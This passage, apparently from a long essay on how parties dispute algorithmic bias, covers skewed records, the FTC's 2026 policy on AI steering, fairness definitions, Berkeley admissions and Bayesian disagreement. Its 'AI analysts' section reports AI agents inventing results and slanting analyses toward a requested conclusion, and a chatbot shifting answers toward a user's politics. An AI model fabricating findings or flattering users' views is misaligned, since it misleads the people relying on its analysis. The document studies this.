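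The parties describe the choice as treating similar individuals alike or treating groups alike. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that only their assumption about the data matters. Someone who trusts the records can use a group measure such as calibration, which lets outcomes differ between groups as much as their recorded base rates differ. Someone who distrusts the records can still compare individuals, but will treat a given score as a greater achievement for a person whose group finds it harder to get. On this view, Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, that equal scores meant about equal reoffending rates, is only as reliable as the arrest records.

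Nobody can tell from the system's own data which assumption is right. If we ignore wrongful arrests, then for each group:

recorded rate = true rate × chance that a reoffender gets arrested

In the earlier example, groups A and B had recorded base rates of 50% and 20%. If police catch every reoffender in both groups, those are also the true rates. If they catch every reoffender in A but only two in five in B, the true rate is 50% in both groups. The arrest records could be identical either way. More records would give a more precise estimate of the recorded rate, and a better model would predict arrests more accurately, but neither would separate the true rate from the share of reoffenders caught. That takes another kind of evidence, such as an anonymous survey about offending, which the parties would then have to trust.

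### How the error rates change when no decision does

In the earlier example, the system flagged 500 of the 1,000 people in group A, and 400 of them had the recorded outcome. Suppose the outcome is a new arrest, and police arrested 100 of those 400 for conduct they ignore in B, only because they patrol A more heavily. A critic could reasonably say that these 100 people did not reoffend in any sense that would count against someone in B.

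Accepting this moves 100 people from the true positives to the false positives. The PPV falls from 400/500, or 0.8, to 300/500, or 0.6. The number of people without the outcome rises from 500 to 600, and 200 of them are now flagged, so the false positive rate rises from 20% to 33%. The system's decisions are the same, but its PPV is no longer equal in both groups, since B's is still 0.8. People without the outcome are now nearly seven times as likely to be flagged in A as in B, up from four times.

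It matters which recorded outcomes are artefacts. The system also did not flag 100 people who had the recorded outcome, and they might have been the ones police arrested for trivial reasons.

| Group A | As recorded | 100 artefacts among the flagged | 100 artefacts among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 33% | 17% |
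| False negative rate | 20% | 25% | 0% |

The system looks better in the last column than in the original records. So a critic who proves that heavy policing inflated A's base rate has not yet proved that the system treats A worse than its published figures suggest. The critic also needs a reason to think that the artefacts are mostly among the flagged. This is plausible if the system uses prior arrests, because it will tend to flag people who live where police make many arrests, and police are also more likely to arrest those people again for something minor.

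Proving that the records are skewed does not prove that the groups have equal base rates, either. A's base rate is 40% in both corrected columns, still twice B's.

### Suspended accounts and a shared measure

After the 2020 presidential election, Twitter suspended far more supporters of Donald Trump than of Joe Biden. Whether this was bias depends on how often each side broke the rules, a base rate that is disputed. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes a study in *Nature* in which Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and colleagues tried to measure part of that base rate.

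The researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They recorded which news sites each user had linked to in the month before the election, then checked nine months later whether the account still worked. Twitter had suspended roughly 880 accounts in the Trump group (19.6%) and 200 in the Biden group (4.5%).

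The researchers needed someone to judge the sources to measure how much misinformation each group had shared, but critics of earlier studies had objected to relying on professional fact-checkers. They therefore had both eight fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of laypeople rate the trustworthiness of the same 60 news sites, the 20 with the highest volume in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. According to MIT Sloan's *Online content moderation*, the Trump group still shared more of them when Republican laypeople did the rating. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, also found that Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking program, flagged 2.3 times as many posts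 by Republicans as by Democrats.

The Republican ratings are the most persuasive evidence here, because any political bias among those raters would presumably have favoured the sites that the Trump group shared. Liberal bias among the raters is therefore a poor explanation of the result. Reason magazine pointed out that the study offered an alternative explanation for a disparity that JD Vance had attributed to political bias.

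The study did not show that Twitter was impartial, and MIT Sloan reports that the analyses do not rule out bias. By the odds formula, the unequal suspensions should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether Twitter was biased, because a neutral policy against low-quality news and a policy designed to hurt Trump supporters would both have suspended more Trump supporters. Rand said he would make the same point if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. He also said the sample did not represent Americans in general.

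The shared measure also has gaps. The raters judged whole sites, so it counted true stories from bad sites as low quality and missed false stories from good ones. Researchers, not the raters, chose the 60 sites. Users can also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to news, such as spam or threats. A Republican who agrees that a site is unreliable may still think that nobody should be suspended for linking to it.

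The method would be hard to apply to COMPAS because even a balanced panel can't examine the offences that police missed, whereas Republicans and Democrats can look at the same news site and rate it.

### Whether correcting for bias is deception

In 2026 a dispute about skewed records turned into one about consumer law. Colorado had passed an AI law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI output that might lead to decisions disfavouring certain people. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), xAI sued to overturn it on 9 April, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law itself forced developers to discriminate. On 27 April a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing the law. In May the state legislature replaced it with a version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries penalties of up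 to $20,000 per violation.

The Federal Trade Commission then proposed to treat some attempts to comply with such laws as deception. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, to companies that market AI systems. A practice is deceptive under the Act if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC's argument, as PPC Land sets it out, has three steps:

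1. AI companies have told customers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems aim for the best and most accurate output possible.
2. A company that secretly steers its system towards another objective breaks that promise. Honest errors caused by technical limits do not count.
3. It makes no difference if the company did this to obey a state law, because a state cannot require what federal law forbids.

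One of the FTC's examples is a developer who, without telling users, trains a model to correct supposed "historical injustices" in the facts. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that the FTC's theory could also apply to companies that train chatbots to avoid responses that discriminate against specific groups.

It is unclear how well the complaint fits Colorado's current law. The state had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), but the FTC says in a footnote that the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

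The FTC has a good case when the records are right. Suppose the outcome in the two-group example is loan default, which a bank can observe directly once it has made a loan. The developer of the scoring system fears liability for flagging 500 people in A and only 200 in B, so it quietly cuts the number flagged in A to 200. Since 500 borrowers in A will default, the system now misses at least 300 of them, up from 100. The bank thought it was paying for the most accurate prediction, so it has a legitimate complaint whatever it thinks about equality between the groups. Ordinary users may be even less likely to notice such steering. PPC Land reports that the FTC cites a figure showing that more than 90% of users do no further fact-checking of AI answers.

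The FTC would not forbid the adjustment either. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), by the law firm BCLP, emphasises that the FTC's proposal calls for companies to disclose steering and does not ban it outright. The disclosure would have to be prominent and lasting, so a line in the terms of service would not be enough.

The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties organisation, replies that the FTC assumes the unadjusted output is accurate. Models learn from data that underrepresent some people and overrepresent communities of colour in undesirable records such as criminal records, so their unadjusted output is likely to be wrong. The ACLU's example is a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that promoted male candidates over female ones because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. A correction would have given employers a more accurate list of the best candidates.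 The ACLU also notes that the FTC itself took action against RealPage, whose automated tenant screening had in some cases wrongly linked prospective tenants to criminal records.

The ACLU also disputes what consumers expect. It argues that consumers include the people a system scores as well as the people who buy it, and that both may reasonably expect the system to obey anti-discrimination law. It cites a survey in which 91% of UK adults said developers should build and use AI in ways that treat people fairly. The survey is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a supporter of the FTC could also want fairness and think the accurate score is the fair one.

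The National Consumer Law Center went further in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, accusing the FTC of claiming that any attempt to remove bias makes a system less accurate. This accusation overstates the FTC's proposal, which is about undisclosed steering, but the FTC's complaint about Colorado does depend on the adjustment making the output worse.

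The FTC's argument against Colorado therefore depends on an assumption close to "what you see is what you get". The ACLU can assume less than "we're all equal", because it only has to show that the records are less accurate for some groups than for others. That would show that a correction can improve accuracy, but not that any particular correction does. If 100 of the arrests in group A are artefacts of policing, its true base rate is 40%. A developer who cut the flags in A to 200 to match B would overcorrect and miss at least half of the 400 real reoffenders.

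A company could describe its adjustment and leave customers to judge it. The statement "We adjust the scores so that both groups get flags at the same rate" is true whichever assumption is right. But the proposal, as PPC Land describes it, requires a company to disclose that it is trading accuracy for another objective. A developer that believes the records are skewed would then have to tell customers that it had made the system less accurate, when it thinks it has made it more accurate.

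### Free-speech objections

Several groups that disagree about discrimination law agree that the FTC should not decide which AI answers are accurate. The ACLU would let Colorado regulate a hiring system because it regards scoring people for jobs, housing or credit as conduct, which governments may regulate. But it would not let the FTC correct a chatbot's politics, because it regards a developer's choices about what a chatbot says as speech, which the First Amendment protects much as it protects a newspaper's editorial choices.

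Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital-rights groups, argue that a language model has no unaltered state that the FTC could tell a developer to restore. After its initial training on text, a model is little use for most tasks until developers train it further, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better, so every usable model reflects somebody's choices. The groups accept that accuracy is easy to define for a medical classifier with labelled data and a clear truth to check its results against. They think accuracy is fuzzier for job applications and incoherent for a language model's behaviour as a whole, though individual factual claims in an answer can still be right or wrong.

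They also ask readers to imagine the FTC telling newspapers that put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy to change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer. They accept that the government may choose which models it buys, but object to it imposing its preferences on everyone else. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety.

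The libertarian Cato Institute objects to both Colorado's law and the FTC's proposal. It agrees with the FTC that the law threatens free speech by pushing companies to change what their models produce, but says the proposal would do the same. It contrasts the FTC's precedents, in which companies hid fees or made medical claims without a scientific study, with the slogans the agency now cites, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Cato asks whether the FTC could also have punished Fox News for calling itself "Fair & Balanced". Fentonmiller (2026) adds in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumer.

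The FTC took comments on its proposed policy statement until 31 July 2026. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Even a final statement would not create new legal duties by itself. PPC Land reported in July that no federal court had ruled on whether Section 5 overrides a state law like Colorado's.

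Cato's hardest question for the FTC is whether it is distortion or accuracy when a model consistently favours one side of a dispute and gives strong evidence for doing so. A court could decide which government may regulate the model without answering that question.

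## When the parties dispute which facts are relevant

Two parties can accept every record as accurate and still disagree about which facts should count. Suppose nobody disputes a bank's records, which show that applicants who spent two years out of work caring for a child default slightly more often than others. The bank counts this career gap against an applicant because it predicts default. Critics reply that most of these applicants are women, so the bank is penalising women for raising children. Whether the bank treats men and women alike depends on whether a woman with the gap is in the same position as a man without it.

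### Treating like cases alike

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that the traditional rule to treat like cases alike has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter. The rule doesn't specify those respects, so people have to choose them by appealing to other values.

Westen argued that once someone has done that, the rule is superfluous. If the bank's policy is to lend to anyone with less than a 5% risk of default, two applicants with a 3% risk will both get loans under that policy. Saying that the bank also treats like cases alike adds nothing. Westen also thought that talk of equality caused confusion and that lawyers should give it up. Cohen accepted part of this argument in *Is Equal Protection Like Oakland?*, agreeing that at least some decisions under the US Constitution's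 equal protection clause make sense only with values from outside the idea of equality.

The main reply to Westen is that the argument shows the rule is insufficient, which few people had denied, but not that it is meaningless. The rule still requires a reason for different treatment. Suppose the bank lends to a man with a two-year career gap and refuses a woman with the same gap and an otherwise identical record. She may have had no right to a loan, and the bank might have been entitled to refuse them both. But because it lent to him, it owes her an explanation, and it is hard to say why without mentioning equality.

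If this reply is right, a bank can usefully show that it applies its own standard consistently. It still can't show that the standard picks out the right facts. Computer scientists who tried to express "treat like cases alike" in mathematics also had to leave it to others to decide which facts make cases alike.

### A measure of similarity

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the definition now known as individual fairness. It requires a measure of distance between any two people, which reflects how different they are for the purposes of the decision. The system may decide partly at random, so each person has some probability of each outcome. The condition is that for any two people x and y:

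difference between their outcome probabilities ≤ d(x, y)

If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, and the distance d between two applicants ranges from 0 to 1, their chances of approval may differ by at most d.

Suppose two bank applicants, Maria and Tom, both have a steady income and no missed payments, but Maria has a two-year career gap. The bank gives Tom a 90% chance of approval. If the gap is irrelevant, the distance between them is 0, and Maria must have a 90% chance too. If the gap puts them 0.3 apart, the bank can give her any chance from 60% upwards. Giving Maria a 70% chance is therefore unfair by the first measure but fair by the second, and the mathematics works equally well with either.

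Dwork and colleagues expect the measure to come from outside the system, typically from a regulator or a civil rights organisation, and want it to be public and open to revision. They describe justifying the assumption that such a measure is available as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. The condition can also be met in a useless way, since a bank that gives everyone the same chance of a loan satisfies it under any measure.

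Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for such a measure had prevented people from using individual fairness, and proposed estimating it from the judgments of a human "fairness arbiter" who knows the field and has no explicit biases. This could save a willing developer a lot of work. But parties who disagree about career gaps would probably also disagree about who is a suitable arbiter.

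### A causal diagram

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead compares a person with the same person in a world where they belonged to another group. A decision is counterfactually fair if its probability would be the same in both worlds. Working out what the other world is like requires a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and equations for how each effect depends on its causes.

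For Maria, the calculation has three steps:

1. Use her actual record to estimate the background facts about her that nobody observes, such as how reliable she is.
2. Change her sex in the diagram and leave those background facts alone.
3. Recalculate everything that her sex affects, and see whether the bank's decision changes.

Suppose the diagram has an arrow from sex to career gap, because people expect mothers but not fathers to leave work. Maria would then probably have no gap if she were a man, so a bank that penalises the gap treats her unfairly. If the diagram leaves out that arrow, because the gap reflects a choice she would have made anyway, she would still have the gap as a man, and the same bank passes the fairness test. Her record and the bank's formula are the same in both cases.

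Kusner and colleagues' method takes the causal model as given. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) states that a system is counterfactually fair only relative to an assumed true causal model, which developers try to approximate with their own. Better data could help the parties agree on which arrows belong in the causal diagram, though past lending records alone may fit several diagrams.

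The parties might still disagree about which facts are relevant even if they agree on the arrows in the causal diagram. The simplest way to comply with the definition is to use only facts that group membership does not affect. Kusner and colleagues consider a world in which prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group, who then default more often because they are out of work. Lending based on even a perfect forecast of default would be unfair under the definition, because group membership is one of the causes of default. The bank could accept the diagram and still object that it will lose the money whatever caused the default. Variants of the definition let a system use only some effects of group membership, but then the parties have to agree on which effects are acceptable.

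### The swap test

In a swap test, the tester exchanges the parties' identities, holds all else fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. The test needs neither a measure nor a diagram. For Maria, the tester resubmits her application with "male" in place of "female". If the system's decisions vary at random, the tester has to submit each version many times and compare the approval rates. Paired-prompt tests of language models apply the same idea to requests from opposing political sides.

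A pass means that changing only the stated identity did not change the decision on the applications tested. A bank that marked women down for being women would probably fail, so a pass is good evidence against that kind of partiality. It is poor evidence against partiality that works through other facts. For example, a bank that never asks about sex will always pass, even if it penalises every career gap because its managers dislike lending to mothers.

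The bank's critics can therefore accept the result and still object. The tester held Maria's career gap fixed as part of "all else", but the critics see the gap as an effect of her being a woman, so they would change it along with her sex. The bank would keep it fixed because it regards the gap as a fact about her finances. The two swap tests could give opposite results for the same system.

A swap test can also fail a system for removing a bias. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer can't observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars. People of a certain race also tend to choose red cars, though they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 points if they belong to that race. A driver of that race with a score of 5 has an aggressiveness of 3, while any other driver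 with the same score has an aggressiveness of 5.

An insurer that sets prices only by taste for red charges these two drivers the same, so it overcharges the safer one. It passes the swap test because it ignores race. A second insurer first subtracts the 2 points associated with race, so it charges equally aggressive drivers the same price and is counterfactually fair. It fails the swap test because its price changes when a tester changes the race on the form but leaves the taste for red the same.

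### Berkeley's graduate admissions

In the best-known real example, the disputed fact was which department each person had applied to. For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell calculated in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) that Berkeley had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have if all 12,763 applicants had an equal chance of admission. A gap that large was extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

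The departments made most of the decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. Of the 85 departments they could test, only four had a statistically significant shortage of women, totaling 26 women, while six had a significant shortage of men, totaling 64.

The shortage of 277 women had come from adding together departments that were very different. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives the figures for the six largest departments:

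| Department | Women admitted | Men admitted | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |
| Total | 30% | 45% | 1,835 | 2,691 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but their overall rate was 15 percentage points lower. About half of the men and 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, which admitted most of their applicants.

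Summarising the six comparisons in one number requires deciding how much each department counts. The University of Pennsylvania page weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. If we weight by the number of women who applied, both rates are 30%. If we weight by the number of men who applied, the rates are 45% for men and 51% for women, mostly because department A counts for much more. So people who agree to compare men and women within departments can still report either no gap or a clear advantage for women.

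Bickel and colleagues estimated how many women each Berkeley department would have admitted if it had treated its applicants alike. The estimates added up to 1,433 women across the campus, and Berkeley admitted 1,493, or 60 more. A difference that large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. Bickel and colleagues concluded that there was a small bias in favour of women, and that in most such cases the admissions committees seemed to be trying to correct long-standing shortages of women in their fields.

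### Whether department should count

Adjusting for department is clearly right if the accusation is against the admissions committees. The English department's committee can choose only among people who apply to English. If it admits men and women at the same rate, it isn't to blame for the engineering department having more places per applicant.

Adjusting for department is harder to defend if the accusation is against the university or the education system as a whole. Bickel and colleagues wrote that women's upbringing and education had "shunted" them towards fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often worse for their careers. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, which girls had been less likely to study. On this view, women ended up with fewer places partly because of the departments they applied to, so adjusting for department removes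 part of what the critics are complaining about. The university may also bear some responsibility if it decides how many students each department can afford to take.

In a causal diagram, arrows run from sex to department and from department to admission. Under a strict reading of counterfactual fairness, the effect of sex along this path is unfair, but a defender of the committees would disagree. The admissions data can't show which view is right. Bickel and colleagues acknowledged that their finding did not deal with "politically or morally defined null hypotheses".

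Comparing admission rates within departments also requires assuming that the men and women who applied to each department were equally qualified. Bickel and colleagues thought this "clearly false in its most extensive sense" but had no practical way to test it. If girls faced more obstacles in mathematics, the women who still applied to engineering might have been better qualified than the men on average, and equal admission rates would conceal a bias against them. Adjusting for test scores could correct for this difference, unless the critics also object to the tests.

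### Twenty-nine analyses of the same data

Most datasets offer many more choices than Berkeley's. In the lawsuit over whether Harvard's admissions discriminated against Asian-American applicants, each side hired a prominent economist, and their reports ran to more than 500 pages. City Journal's *How to Detect Discrimination* describes how subtle changes to the statistical model removed the finding of bias.

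Each of those economists worked for one side. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) studied analysts who worked for neither. They recruited 61 analysts in 29 teams and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Every team received the same records of 2,053 players in the top English, French, German and Spanish leagues, and of every referee those players had played under in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question had rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

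The teams reported their results as odds ratios, the odds of a red card for the darkest-skinned players divided by the odds for the lightest-skinned players. The estimates ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant tendency for dark-skinned players to receive more red cards, and nine found no significant effect.

Much of the analysts' freedom was in choosing which other facts to take into account, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations. For example, if defenders commit more serious fouls and dark-skinned players more often play in defence, ignoring position could make a fair referee look biased. But a critic might say that coaches put dark-skinned players in defence because of a stereotype, which would make position a little like department at Berkeley. There was a more ordinary but good reason to be wary of adjusting for club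 and league, since the data listed each player's current ones, not those he played for when he got the card.

The spread does not seem to come from prejudice or incompetence, since the analysts' prior beliefs about the answer, their expertise and their peers' ratings of their work explained little of it. The study also doesn't show that the data could support any conclusion, because no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction. But a football association accused of tolerating racist referees could have hired one of the nine teams that found no significant effect, and its critics could have hired one of the 20 that found one, without either side hiring anyone dishonest.

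### Whether analysts find what they favour

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue that analysts' politics influence such choices. They reanalysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams first stated whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. The teams then used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, and produced 1,253 estimates. Of the estimates by anti-immigration teams, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of those by pro-immigration teams.

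The two camps' average estimates were close together. But after Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines and experience, the gap was as large as the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of all estimates. Five research design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of this gap.

Breznau co-wrote an earlier analysis of the same experiment, which controlled for the teams' design choices and found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau now say that controlling for design choices was a mistake, because ideology affects the estimates through those choices, so controlling for them hides its effect. A critic of Berkeley could object to controlling for department for the same reason.

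Borjas and Breznau's own finding was then disputed over its controls. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reported that Borjas and Breznau's coding of academic disciplines effectively dropped 80 estimates, from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams restored, the effect of ideology was no longer significant. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the reanalysis, adds that the effect was insignificant in 81 of Auspurg and Brüderl's 84 models. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. The result depends so heavily on one way of adjusting for discipline that it is weak evidence that analysts' politics shape their estimates. It is better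 evidence that the choice of controls can decide whether a study finds bias, even in a study of researchers.

### AI analysts

A party that wants a favourable analysis can now use AI agents instead of recruiting 29 teams. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents based on four language models analyse the red-card data and two other datasets nearly 5,000 times. They told every agent which quantity to estimate and left the other choices open. A separate AI auditor then rejected about a third of the runs, some of which contained invented results. The remaining analyses still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis.

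Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis made a large one. The share of analyses in favour was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most aggressive instructions than under the most sceptical, depending on the dataset. The auditor narrowed this gap by rejecting many of the aggressive runs, but did not close it. So an auditor that checks each analysis for errors can't fully protect the other party from a client who runs hundreds of analyses and publishes the most favourable one.

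Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a political viewpoint is enough to change an AI's results. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents told to be for or against immigration reached different conclusions from the same data. The two sides' Z statistics (the number of standard errors an estimate lies from zero) differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 among human researchers. But in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), giving two AI agents an anti-immigration belief barely moved their average estimates, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

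The choice of model may explain part of the difference. *Inference after coding agents* (November 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still tended to produce results that matched its assigned view of immigration. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent assigned a pro- or anti-immigration view reported a significant result supporting that view, and the gap between the two sides was close to zero.

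If newer models perform this well on other questions, a party could no longer get the answer it wanted just by saying which side it was on. But the AI would still have to choose which facts to adjust for. An AI analyst that always compared men and women within departments would tell both Berkeley and its critics that the university had not discriminated against women. It would pass a swap test on who was asking, but the critics would still say that adjusting for department had removed the disparity they were complaining about.

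## Why shared evidence can leave an accusation of bias standing

So far the parties have disagreed because they used different criteria, trusted different records or adjusted for different facts. Two reasonable people may also disagree about whether a system is biased after seeing all the same evidence and discussing it honestly. A theorem in probability theory gives grounds to expect agreement, but only under conditions that parties to a bias dispute rarely meet.

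### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior for a claim, and their conclusions about it are common knowledge, those conclusions must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's conclusion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people have it if they tell each other their conclusions and trust each other.

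Aumann gives the example of two people and a coin of unknown bias. Both start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof starts with the set of situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability is 70%, she would hold that probability in every one of those situations, so the claim must have a 70% probability across the whole set. The same reasoning applies to the second person's probability. Since both start from the same prior and consider the same set, their probabilities must be equal.

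A developer and its critics usually meet neither condition. They start with different priors about whether the company would slant its system, and neither fully trusts what the other reports. Aumann also had doubts about the common prior. He cited the economist John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree "heartily". They may also suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

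### Disagreement after unlimited data

People with different priors may not come to agree, even after seeing a lot of the same evidence. In the standard model of learning, two people who watch a long series of signals both eventually find the truth, as long as they know how often a signal is right and neither rules out the truth at the start. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, showed that this result can fail if people are even slightly unsure how to interpret the signals.

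Their argument can apply to a lending system that auditors examine thousands of times, where each audit is either favourable or unfavourable. A critic gives the system a 1/3 chance of being impartial, and a supporter gives it 2/3. The critic expects auditors to be right 80% of the time, and the supporter expects 90%. Each is 99% sure that their estimate of the auditors' accuracy is within one percentage point of the true figure, but leaves a 1% chance that the share of favourable audits could be anything, whether or not the system is impartial.

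Suppose 80% of the audits are favourable. The critic expected this share from an impartial system, and is now more than 99.9% sure that it is one. The supporter expected 90% if the system was impartial and 10% if it was not. Since 80% fits neither, the supporter decides the audits are uninformative and stays at 2/3. If 90% are favourable, the supporter becomes nearly certain and the critic stays at 1/3. Whatever the share, they end up at least 33 percentage points apart, and more audits can't bring them closer because both already know the share.

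Before the audits, each party expects that it will learn the truth and that the other won't. Afterwards, because both have seen the same long record, they agree about what the next audits will find and disagree only about what the record means.

The sharp cut-offs make this example extreme, because most people who expected 90% would not dismiss 80% altogether. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how likely people think large departures from their expectations are. Roughly, the parties still come to agree if both consider such departures extremely improbable, as under a normal distribution, but they may not if they consider them somewhat more likely. Their beliefs can also stay close for a long time before they diverge.

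People can reasonably distrust evidence that looks too good. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate for promotion with five papers there looks better than one with three, but a candidate with 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. Similarly, a developer that reported a perfect record on thousands of bias tests might make its critics doubt the tests.

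### Judging a source by its answers

People usually can't check a source's quality directly. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) starts from the observation that a rational person in this position will rate a source more highly when its reports match their expectations. Two people with different expectations will therefore judge the same source differently.

Suppose two parties disagree about whether a factual claim, X, is true, and they ask a chatbot. The chatbot is either accurate, giving the right answer 90% of the time, or biased, always answering "not X". Both parties think there is a 30% chance that it is biased, but one thinks X is 80% likely to be true and the other thinks it is 20% likely. The chatbot answers "not X".

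| | Thinks X 80% likely | Thinks X 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an accurate chatbot answers "not X" | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 | 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 |
| Chance that it is accurate and answers "not X" | 0.7 × 0.26 = 0.182 | 0.7 × 0.74 = 0.518 |
| Chance that it is biased and answers "not X" | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Chance of bias after the answer | 0.3 ÷ 0.482 = 62% | 0.3 ÷ 0.818 = 37% |

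The parties began with the same suspicion of the chatbot, saw the same answer and made no mistakes, yet one now thinks it is probably biased and the other thinks it probably isn't. If the chatbot gives the same kind of answer to two more questions that divide them in the same way, the first party's estimate of the probability of bias rises to 96% and the second's to 51%. The second party also becomes fairly sure of bias, but only after many such answers, reaching 90% after ten, because even someone who usually agrees with the chatbot would expect an accurate one to disagree with them sometimes.

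A single answer of "X" would convince both parties that the chatbot is unbiased, since the biased version never gives that answer. Real developers could get around this by having a biased system occasionally give answers that go against its bias.

Gentzkow and Shapiro use the same inference to explain why news companies slant their reports. A company that wants a reputation for quality has a reason to tell customers what they already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. A chatbot could do this separately for each user. In the small audit of ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party when memory was on. By this logic, such a shift would make the chatbot seem more reliable to both Democrats and Republicans while making it less impartial between them. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less slant when customers get independent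 evidence about the truth.

### Small biases in people's own reasoning

The parties in the chatbot example reason perfectly. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) instead model people who have a small political bias without knowing it and use their own reasoning to decide which sources to trust. In the model, this small bias can lead to a large difference in trust.

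Suppose a woman's reasoning about political facts is only slightly better than guessing, with a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfect source would then have a correlation of only 0.1 with her reasoning, so she learns to treat weak agreement as a good sign. Her reasoning also has a correlation of 0.05 with the conservative position, though she believes it has none. She then meets a source that repeats conservative positions, which in this example have no relation to the truth. Its correlation with her reasoning is 0.05, half that of a perfect source, so she infers that its correlation with the truth is 0.5. She therefore trusts it more than a neutral source whose correlation with the truth is actually 0.4.

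Seeing a wider range of sources may not help her. Gentzkow and colleagues show that people who see every source can end up disagreeing as much as, or more than, people who see only sources on their own side. Disagreement generally stays small if everyone relies on one unbiased source, even if they are biased themselves. That is encouraging for a shared AI system, but the parties would first have to accept it as their shared source. In the model, small biases can also cause large disagreements again once slanted sources are available alongside the unbiased one.

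### The hostile media effect

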